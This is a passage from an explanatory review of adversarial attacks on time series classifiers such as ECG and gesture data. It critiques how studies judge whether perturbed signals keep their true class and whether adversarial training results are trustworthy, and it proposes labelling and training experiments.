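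Researchers disagree about which changes people notice. Gu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification with Local Perturbations*, assume that viewers notice slow changes, such as a shift in level, more readily than fast oscillation, so their attack removes the slow part of each perturbation. Han and colleagues and Tamura and colleagues reduced the fast changes instead, because abrupt changes look unnatural in a heartbeat or a pen stroke.

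The computed measures conflict in the same way. In the earlier four-step example, the lift scores better than the jitter on Chen and colleagues' smoothness measure. The jitter scores better on Gu and colleagues' measure, the size of the slow part, which is zero for the jitter and 0.2 for the lift. Both assumptions could be right for different signals, since a noisy sound recording can hide oscillation that would spoil a smooth pen stroke. Han and colleagues tested their assumption by asking people to spot the altered signals, whereas Gu and colleagues relied on computed measures.

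Gu and colleagues measured l2 distance, DTW distance and the size of the slow part. Their attack scored better than six others on all three, with an l2 distance about 17.4% lower. The attack filters out the slow part, so it would be expected to score well on that measure. The l2 distances are hard to interpret. On the ECG dataset they range from about 10 to 19, although the stated limit for every attack was 0.25, so they may be totals over many signals.

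The attack concentrates on the shapelets that best separate the classes and changes the rest of the signal only a tenth as much. This makes misclassification easier, but it also alters the parts of the signal that best indicate its true class. In GunPoint, adding fast oscillation to the bump that marks the drawing of a gun would probably leave the bump visible, because its average height would stay about the same. But if fast vibration indicates a machine fault, the same kind of change could add signs of a fault to a normal recording.

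Anyone who can read can check the class of a handwritten character. Tamura and colleagues attacked recordings of pen movements by editing their timing. In each round, their program inserts a point halfway between two neighbours where the input matters little to the classifier, and deletes a point where it matters most. The number of points stays the same, and the drawn shape usually changes little. On handwritten digits, the attack cut the network's accuracy from 98.9% to 25.5%. For some digits, one insertion and one deletion were enough to cause an error.

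Tamura and colleagues measured resemblance by drawing each character as a small image and comparing it with the original, both pixel by pixel and by structural similarity, a score that reaches 1 for identical images. On digits, their attack scored 0.75 and the Carlini-Wagner attack 0.76. The six other attacks, which add visible jitter, scored between 0.52 and 0.58.

Tamura and colleagues did not ask anyone to read the characters. For future work, they propose a human evaluation of how natural the handwriting looks, which is a different property from its class. Having people read the characters would be a worthwhile test because deletions can remove parts that identify a character. Under this attack, the classifier tends to label a 9 as a 1 or a 7, and a person might do the same if the deletions had removed enough of the loop. Digits that needed only one edit are much more likely to have kept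 their class, since the examples shown look nearly identical to the originals.

### Which class does it belong to?

In Wang and colleagues' other study, 65 volunteers did a task close to assigning classes. Each question showed one altered heartbeat twice, once among recordings of its original class and once among recordings of the class that the network had wrongly predicted. The volunteers chose the group that the heartbeat fitted better, without knowing which group was which. TSFool generated all seven altered heartbeats.

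| Heartbeat | Votes for original class | Votes for wrong class | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 41 | 4 |
| 2 | 13 | 48 | 4 |
| 3 | 55 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | 37 | 22 | 6 |
| 5 | 47 | 13 | 5 |
| 6 | 55 | 8 | 2 |
| 7 | 31 | 28 | 6 |
| **Total** | **258** | **164** | **33** |

Wang and colleagues count this as five out of seven for the original class and take it as support for the Camouflage Coefficient, their measure of where a signal lies between two classes. But the volunteers were nearly evenly split on heartbeat 7 and clearly preferred the wrong class for heartbeats 1 and 2. Heartbeat 3, the published example, had the widest margin in favour of the original class.

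The table also shows why the comparison with projected gradient descent cannot establish which class an altered heartbeat belongs to. The two studies appear to use the same heartbeats in the same order. If they do, 58 of the 65 volunteers preferred TSFool's version of heartbeat 2 to the projected gradient descent version, but 48 thought TSFool's version fitted the wrong class better.

The 455 votes cover only seven heartbeats, too few to estimate how often TSFool changes the true class. If two of the seven had changed, the rate for all heartbeats altered by the attack could be anywhere from about 4% to 71%. Wang and colleagues also don't mention including unaltered heartbeats in the questions. Without them for comparison, it is impossible to tell whether the attack caused the votes for the wrong class or the original heartbeats were already hard to classify.

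Experts can judge the class of a time series as well as match shapes. Han and colleagues used ECG recordings from four classes: normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation, other rhythms and noise. Their attack changed the network's diagnosis for 74% of the test ECGs that it had classified correctly. Two doctors then judged whether the original and altered traces in 250 pairs came from the same class. On average, they judged that 246.5 pairs did, so the other 1.4% may have changed class.

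Part of this agreement may come from the side-by-side format, because a doctor can answer "same" for two nearly identical traces without diagnosing either. Han and colleagues describe no pairs that belonged to different classes, so a doctor who always answered "same" would have scored 250. The 1.4% is also slightly below the disagreement between cardiologists in the arrhythmia study described earlier, so it could be just normal variation in judgement.

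Han and colleagues then made 1,000 variants of an altered ECG by adding a little noise and smoothing the result, and the network misclassified all of them. It also misclassified ECGs made by joining the left half of one variant to the right half of another. This shows that adversarial ECGs are common near the original. Han and colleagues report no diagnoses by doctors for these variants, so the count of valid examples is still based on the 250 pairs.

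Chen and colleagues avoided side-by-side comparison by shuffling 48 original and altered ECGs together and having three cardiologists sort them into four classes. The altered traces always received the same labels as the originals. This is the most direct evidence that an attack on a real time series can change a classifier's prediction without changing the true class. The sample is small, however. Even if all 48 traces had been altered, finding no label changes would be compatible with a true rate of label change of up to about 6%.

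The way people tell the classes apart helps explain the result. Han and colleagues note that people read ECGs by coarse features, such as the time between beats and the shape of the small wave before each one. Atrial fibrillation appears as an irregular rhythm, and a small, smooth change in voltage does not move the beats. So the result may not carry over to a machine whose fault depends on the exact height of a peak, or to attacks that shift a signal in time.

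### How to design a labelling study

The judges in a good study name the class of one signal at a time. They don't know whether it is altered or what the classifier predicted. They can answer "none of these", since an attack may push a signal out of every class. No judge sees both versions of the same recording, because a judge who remembers the original may repeat its label. For each recording, one group of judges can label the original and another the altered version.

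The judges also need to label signals that have not been attacked. *Robustness of convolutional neural networks to physiological electrocardiogram noise* reports that noise affects how well both clinicians and programs detect abnormalities in ECGs. If judges mislabel an altered ECG, the original may have been hard to label, any noise may have had the same effect, or the alteration may have changed the true class. Testing the judges on different sets of signals separates these explanations.

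| Signals to include | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Unaltered recordings | Measure how often judges get the class wrong without an attack |
| Recordings with random noise of the same size as the attack | Check whether noise alone confuses the judges |
| Recordings with a deliberate change of class, such as a gun trace with its bump flattened and a dip added | Check that the judges notice such changes |
| Successful attacks | Count the valid adversarial examples |
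| Failed attacks | Find changes of class that the classifier missed |

Before the study starts, the experimenter sets a pass mark on unaltered signals, for example 90% correct, and excludes judges who fall below it. For GunPoint, the experimenter could teach volunteers to look for the bump and the dip, then test them on new traces. The plots should look the way they do in the judges' normal work, with the same scale for every signal if height matters.

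The error rate on unaltered signals then allows a correction. Suppose there are two classes, and judges disagree with the recorded label for a share e of unaltered signals and a share p of altered ones. If an attack changed the true class of a share q, and judges err equally often on both kinds of signal, then

p = q(1 − e) + (1 − q)e, so q = (p − e) / (1 − 2e).

With e at 8% and p at 20%, about 14% of the altered signals have really changed class.

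The same formula shows how much the missing controls matter in Wang and colleagues' study. Excluding neutral votes, 39% of votes went to the wrong class. If volunteers misclassify 10% of unaltered heartbeats, this suggests that about 36% of the altered ones changed class. If they misclassify 35%, the estimate falls to about 13%. Both estimates are very rough because the study used only seven heartbeats.

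Judges should also agree with each other more often than chance would predict. Suppose two judges each call 90 of 100 traces normal and 10 faulty, and they give the same label to 90 traces. Random labeling in those proportions would produce agreement on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of traces on average. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, divides the excess over chance by the largest possible excess. Here it is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, where 1 would be perfect agreement. When judges disagree this much, a majority vote may not identify the true label, and the experimenter should report the disputed signals separately.

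Results for each class can reveal changes that an average hides. Suppose a dataset has 180 normal signals and 20 faulty ones, and an attack changes the true class of 10 faulty signals. The overall rate is only 5%, but the attack has removed the fault from half of the faulty signals. The rate may also depend on the direction of the change, since removing a bump may be easier than creating one.

The precision of the result depends more on the number of signals than on the number of judges. If a study of 100 altered signals finds that none changed class, the true rate of class changes could still be about 3%. Extra votes on the same 100 signals make each label more reliable but don't reduce this uncertainty much.

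### When no person can judge

Some classes have no visible sign that a judge could rely on. For example, neural networks can predict weak pumping of the heart from an ECG, but cardiologists normally diagnose it with an ultrasound scan. Sokerin and colleagues' six datasets include spectrographs of two types of coffee and a version of GunPoint in which the classes are male and female actors. Volunteers could say which class an altered trace resembles, but for classes like these their answers would be a weak guide to the true label. The same is true of experts who can't classify the unaltered signals correctly, even if they agree with each other.

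For simulated data, the experimenter can calculate the most probable class from the formulas that generated the data. For some machines, an engineer could run the equipment until its sensor produces a trace very close to the altered one, then inspect the equipment. If several conditions produce the same trace, repeated runs would show how often each one does. Neither method works for weak pumping of the heart, because the scan was paired with the original recording and no patient produced the altered one. A researcher can still take the label from the recorded event, but that establishes what was true of the patient, not what the altered trace shows.

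## Does adversarial training reveal whether labels were kept?

Relabelling altered signals takes time and often expertise, so Belkhouja and Doppa also use an indirect check based on adversarial training, which gives each perturbed signal the label of its original. If an attack has changed the true class, the classifier learns from a wrong label, which should lower its accuracy on unaltered recordings (clean accuracy). Otherwise, clean accuracy should hold steady or rise. The check is inconclusive because clean accuracy can also fall when every label is right, or rise when some are wrong.

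### Results on unaltered signals

Belkhouja and Doppa trained networks on signals from TSA-STAT, their attack that preserves summary statistics, and from three norm-based attacks. Training on TSA-STAT signals raised clean accuracy from 90% to 97% for one network on Synthetic Control and from 83% to 96% for another on Chlorine Concentration. Training on signals from the norm-based attacks often lowered clean accuracy, and the fast gradient sign method lowered it the most.

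Belkhouja and colleagues ran the same comparison for DTW-AR, their attack based on time warping. Training on examples from each norm-based attack lowered clean accuracy on at least one dataset, while training on DTW-AR examples left it level or raised it on the five main datasets. They also trained networks on signals warped by deleting random time steps and stretching the rest back to the original length.

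| Dataset | Ordinary training | With random warping | With DTW-AR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atrial Fibrillation | 40% | 42% | 42% |
| Epilepsy | 95% | 90% | 98% |
| ERing | 94% | 90% | 96% |
| Heartbeat | 70% | 70% | 75% |
| RacketSports | 86% | 86% | 86% |

Some of these gains are tiny. Atrial Fibrillation has only 15 test recordings, so two percentage points is less than one recording. Heartbeat has 205, so its gain of five points is about ten recordings. That gain moves the network's accuracy from just below to just above 72%, the score it would get by labelling every recording "abnormal".

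The random warping results weaken the indirect argument. Deleting a few time steps from a recording of someone running should still leave a recording of someone running, yet training on such signals lowered scores by five points on Epilepsy and four on ERing. These drops are more likely to be an ordinary side effect of the training than the result of many changed labels, which is what the argument implies.

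### Why clean accuracy can fall when the labels are right

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that a classifier sometimes has to give up clean accuracy to resist attacks. In a sensor version of their example, each signal has one large reading, either +1 or −1, whose sign matches the class 95% of the time. It also has 900 noisy readings with a standard deviation of 1, which average 0.1 in one class and −0.1 in the other. Within each class, the mean of these 900 readings has a standard deviation of only about 0.03, so its sign identifies the class 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who can shift every reading by 0.2 can reverse that sign, making a classifier that relies on it wrong nearly every time. Adversarial training leads the classifier to use the large reading instead. It then scores 95% with or without the attack, about five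 points below its earlier clean accuracy.

Whether the labels in this example were right depends on the oracle. They were right if the oracle is the recorded event. An ideal classifier that used only the altered trace would assign the other class, because the 900 shifted readings are now much stronger evidence for that class than the large reading is for the original one. Belkhouja and Doppa's concern about labels assumes an oracle that uses only the trace, and the inherited labels are wrong under that oracle, so the example does not refute their argument.

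*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) avoids this ambiguity by showing that adding correctly labelled examples can make a model worse when it has too little data to determine the right rule. Suppose a model must predict a number from three measurements, and the true rule is to add the first and the third. The only training signal is (0, 0, 1), with the value 1. Many sets of weights fit it, and the model uses the smallest, (0, 0, 1). If we add the altered signal (1, 1, 0), whose true value is also 1, the smallest weights that fit both signals are (0.5, 0.5, 1), so the model wrongly uses the second measurement. If the first two measurements in new signals are uncorrelated, with means of zero and variances of 1 and 9, the average squared error rises from 1 to 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 9 = 2.5.

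Raghunathan and colleagues found that adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the photograph dataset, reduced clean accuracy less as they added labelled images. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, whereas Synthetic Control has 300 training signals and Chlorine Concentration has 467, so time series experiments may be especially prone to this loss of accuracy.

A classifier can also lose accuracy because it stops using a shortcut. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) explains that high accuracy on one dataset often depends on correlations specific to that dataset, and that methods for improving robustness discourage their use. In the earlier gesture example, a network that stopped using the starting height would do worse on test recordings from the same source, even though every label was correct.

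The fast gradient sign method may have done poorly for yet another reason. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) compared several single-step attacks for training a network that classifies photographs. Accuracy on unaltered photographs was 76.8% without adversarial training, 74.9% with the fast gradient sign method and 76.4% with a similar attack that aims at a random class. Both attacks were limited to changes of at most 16 of 256 brightness levels, which are very unlikely to turn one kind of object into another. The method therefore seems to lower accuracy even when labels are kept, so its last place in the time series comparison is weak evidence that it changed more labels than the other attacks.

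### Why a gain does not prove the labels right

Extra training signals can help a network simply by adding variety. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that adversarial training acts as a regulariser, which stops a network from fitting accidental details of its training data. This helps most when labelled examples are scarce. Tsipras and colleagues saw the same pattern on handwritten digits, where adversarial training raised accuracy on clean images when there were few training images and lowered it when there were many.

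The networks in the TSA-STAT experiments had plenty of room to improve. On Synthetic Control, ordinary training gave 90% accuracy, while a nearest-neighbour classifier with DTW reaches 99.3%. A network that far behind a simple method might gain from many kinds of extra data. Random warping improved results less than DTW-AR did, so variety alone may not explain DTW-AR's gains, but nobody compared the two methods using changes of the same size.

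Wrong labels can also leave clean accuracy unchanged. In the four machine recordings from earlier, a peak of 1.0 or more means a fault. Suppose the classifier puts its threshold at 1.2, halfway between the closest normal and faulty peaks, and an attacker then moves every peak 0.3 towards the other class.

| Original peak | Altered peak | Inherited label | True label after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
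| 0.6 | 0.9 | normal | normal |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | normal | **faulty** |
| 1.6 | 1.3 | faulty | faulty |
| 1.9 | 1.6 | faulty | faulty |

One in four altered signals has the wrong label. After training on these signals as well, the classifier still puts its threshold at 1.2, halfway between 1.1 and 1.3, so its clean accuracy cannot change. It still misses real faults with peaks between 1.0 and 1.2, but these errors don't affect its accuracy on a test set with no recordings in that range.

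Clean accuracy is a better test when an altered signal closely resembles real signals of another class. If TSA-STAT had turned most of Synthetic Control's rising trends into ordinary falling ones, the network would have trained on many near-identical falling trends, some labelled "falling" and some "rising", and would have been very unlikely to reach 97% clean accuracy. The gain is therefore reasonable evidence that the attack did not reverse most of the trends in this way. It is much weaker evidence about signals that changed class but kept some trace of the attack, because the network could learn to treat signals with that trace differently.

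### What wrong labels do to a network

*Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (Dong, Liu and Shang, 2021) examines the effect of inherited labels on image classifiers. It treats the true label as a set of probabilities. If a training set contains many altered photographs of cats, each with a 90% probability of being a cat and all labelled "cat", about 10% of those labels are effectively wrong, even though "cat" is still the best answer for each one. Under certain assumptions about how smoothly these probabilities vary, the paper derives a minimum level of label noise. For small changes to the images, this minimum grows with the size of the change and is lower when the original images are unambiguous.

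To look for the effect, they adversarially altered 5,000 CIFAR-10 images by up to 16/255 per pixel and trained a network on these fixed images in the ordinary way. Its test error fell at first and then rose, a pattern that noisy labels can produce. Random noise five times as strong did not cause the rise. This fits their explanation, but adversarial changes differ from random noise in other ways, so the result does not show how many images became ambiguous.

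They then replaced the inherited labels with softer ones. Each new label mixed the original label with the predictions that an earlier, adversarially trained network made for the altered image. The table gives the accuracies at the end of training, with an attack that could change each pixel by up to 8/255.

| Dataset | Under attack, inherited labels | Under attack, revised labels | Clean, inherited labels | Clean, revised labels |
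|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 41.4% | 48.8% | 84.9% | 84.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 19.8% | 26.2% | 57.4% | 59.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 15.4% | 18.4% | 47.6% | 47.6% |

The revised labels clearly improved accuracy under attack but hardly affected clean accuracy. If Dong and colleagues are right that the inherited labels were noisy, clean accuracy was a poor way to detect the noise. The comparison is imperfect because a network, not people, produced the revised labels, and softer labels can help training even when the original ones are correct.

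*Addressing Neural Network Robustness with Mixup and Targeted Labeling Adversarial Training* (2020) also found only a small effect on clean accuracy. Its method uses labels that include the attack's target class. Clean accuracy was 69.4% with these labels, compared with 68.3% for a similar targeted attack with inherited labels. The revised labels were based on the attack's target, without anyone judging what the altered image showed.

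### The circular scoring of robustness

Both time series papers also report that adversarial training made networks better at classifying perturbed signals. But Belkhouja and colleagues score the predictions against the original labels, which assumes that the perturbations did not change the signals' true labels.

Suppose an attack alters 100 gun traces from GunPoint and 30 of them now show pointing. A perfect classifier labels 70 as gun and 30 as point, so it scores 70% against the original labels. A classifier that has learned to label all 100 as gun scores 100%, even though it is wrong about the 30 that now show pointing.

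Belkhouja and Doppa make a related argument for TSA-STAT. They reason that if norm-based attacks suited time series, a network trained on those attacks would also resist TSA-STAT, but TSA-STAT still fools such networks. This shows that TSA-STAT makes changes the training did not cover, and some of those changes could alter the true class. For example, training on small jitters does not teach a network to keep answering "rising" when an attack has made the signal fall, and "rising" would then be the wrong answer.

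### Higher accuracy with the attack than without it

In one set of DTW-AR results, the adversarially trained network was more accurate on perturbed signals than on clean ones in four of the five datasets, which looks too good.

| Dataset | Clean signals | DTW-AR signals |
|---|---|---|
| Atrial Fibrillation | 42% | 82% |
| Epilepsy | 98% | 96% |
| ERing | 96% | 99% |
| Heartbeat | 75% | 96% |
| RacketSports | 86% | 92% |

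If an attack could choose the worst permitted change for each signal, accuracy under attack could never exceed clean accuracy, because leaving the signal unchanged is always permitted. Kurakin and colleagues remark that higher accuracy under attack would mean the adversary was helping the classifier.

Robustness, meaning stable predictions, cannot explain these figures. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) points out that when clean accuracy is below one half, greater stability alone cannot produce high accuracy on perturbed inputs. Clean accuracy on Atrial Fibrillation is 42%, so a network whose predictions never changed would also score 42% on the perturbed signals. If the clean and perturbed scores for Heartbeat come from the same recordings, the attack changed the prediction from wrong to right on at least 21% of them.

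One possible reason is label leaking, in which the perturbation reveals the original label. Kurakin and colleagues found this when they trained and tested a network with the fast gradient sign method. The network's accuracy was 76.6% on clean photographs and up to 88.7% on perturbed ones. The attack uses the true label to compute its single step, and they believe the network learned to recognise the resulting pattern. When they switched to an attack that targeted the least likely class and did not use the true label, accuracy on perturbed photographs stayed below clean accuracy.

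Suppose an attack on the machine's signals always sets the first reading to +0.1 when the original signal is normal and to −0.1 when it is faulty. A network could then recover the original label of every perturbed signal from that reading, without using the peak. It would score 100% against the inherited labels even if the attack had changed the true class of every signal.

It is uncertain whether DTW-AR leaks labels. Kurakin and colleagues found that label leaking disappeared with attacks that take many steps, presumably because their results are less predictable. DTW-AR takes up to 5,000 steps. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports leaking even when the attack does not receive the true label, but it also links the effect to single-step attacks.

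DTW-AR may also leak the true label through its choice of target. Belkhouja and Doppa define the target class in TSA-STAT as different from the true class. If DTW-AR follows the same rule, it pushes every normal recording in Heartbeat towards "abnormal" and every abnormal one towards "normal". The attack continues until the target class leads by 5 logits, which may leave a recognisable trace of that class. A network that detected the trace could give the opposite answer. Belkhouja and colleagues mention the risk of leaking as one reason for limiting the size of perturbations from the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent, but a size limit would not remove this clue.

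The choice of test examples could also produce the high scores without any leak. In a closely related test of DTW-AR training, Belkhouja and colleagues counted only perturbed signals that had fooled the original network. If they used the same filter here, and applied it only to signals the original network had classified correctly before the attack, the perturbed test set would leave out the hardest signals. Suppose the original network classifies 140 of 200 recordings correctly, and the attack fools it on all 140. After adversarial training, the network classifies 150 of the 200 clean recordings correctly, including 136 of those 140. If 134 of those 136 are still classified correctly after the attack, the network scores 75% on clean signals and 96% (134 of 140) on perturbed ones, the same as for Heartbeat, even though no wrong prediction has become right.

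The same filter could explain the Atrial Fibrillation result. The original network's 40% accuracy corresponds to 6 of the 15 test recordings, and 5 correct answers out of 6 would be 83%, close to the reported 82%.

The filter also means the attacker prepared those signals for a different network. A network trained on earlier output from the same attack may learn the patterns in its signals, and a fresh attack on the new network could be much more successful.

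### An experiment to separate the explanations

The most useful experiment would train every network on the same perturbed signals, produced in advance, and change only the labels. Judges who do not know the original labels would name the class of each signal. For Cylinder-Bell-Funnel, the formulas that generate the data could supply the labels instead. The experimenter would exclude signals that belong to no class.

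The experimenter would then train networks of the same design, for the same number of steps, on five kinds of data:

- unaltered signals only;
- unaltered signals and copies with random noise;
- unaltered signals and perturbed signals with inherited labels;
- unaltered signals and the same perturbed signals with revised labels;
- unaltered signals and the same perturbed signals, with as many label changes as in the revised set but applied to signals picked at random.

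The last group is used to test whether correct revisions matter or any change to the labels has a similar effect. If revision changes 12% of the labels, 12% of this group's labels would also be changed.

| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Inherited labels are wrong and harm training | Revised labels give higher clean accuracy than inherited ones, and random label changes do not |
| Robustness costs accuracy even with correct labels | Clean accuracy falls by about the same amount with inherited and revised labels |
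| Extra variety helps | Clean accuracy rises with both sets of labels, and also with random noise |

More than one explanation may be true, so the sizes of the differences matter. The experimenter should repeat each training run from several random starting points, because a difference of ten recordings on Heartbeat could easily be due to chance.

To compare attacks fairly, the changes they make should also be equal in size, and so should the noise in the second group. Dong and colleagues' analysis links larger changes to more label noise, and Tsipras and colleagues found that clean accuracy fell as they trained against stronger attacks. The TSA-STAT experiments kept the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent below an ε of 0.4 but set no such limit on TSA-STAT itself. Because changes of equal l2 length can look very different, the experimenter should also report the largest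 change to any single value.

Two further checks would help explain the high scores on perturbed signals. Reporting clean and perturbed accuracy for the same recordings would show how much of the gap comes from the filter. To test for label leaking, the experimenter could draw the attack's target at random from all the classes, including the original one, so that the target gives no clue to the original label. If accuracy on perturbed signals then drops sharply, the network was probably using the attack to identify the label. In both checks, the experimenter should run new attacks on the trained network and score its predictions against independent labels.

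Before any training, the relabelling would show how often the attack changed the true class. The training runs would then show how much the wrong labels harmed the model, and whether clean accuracy could have revealed them.
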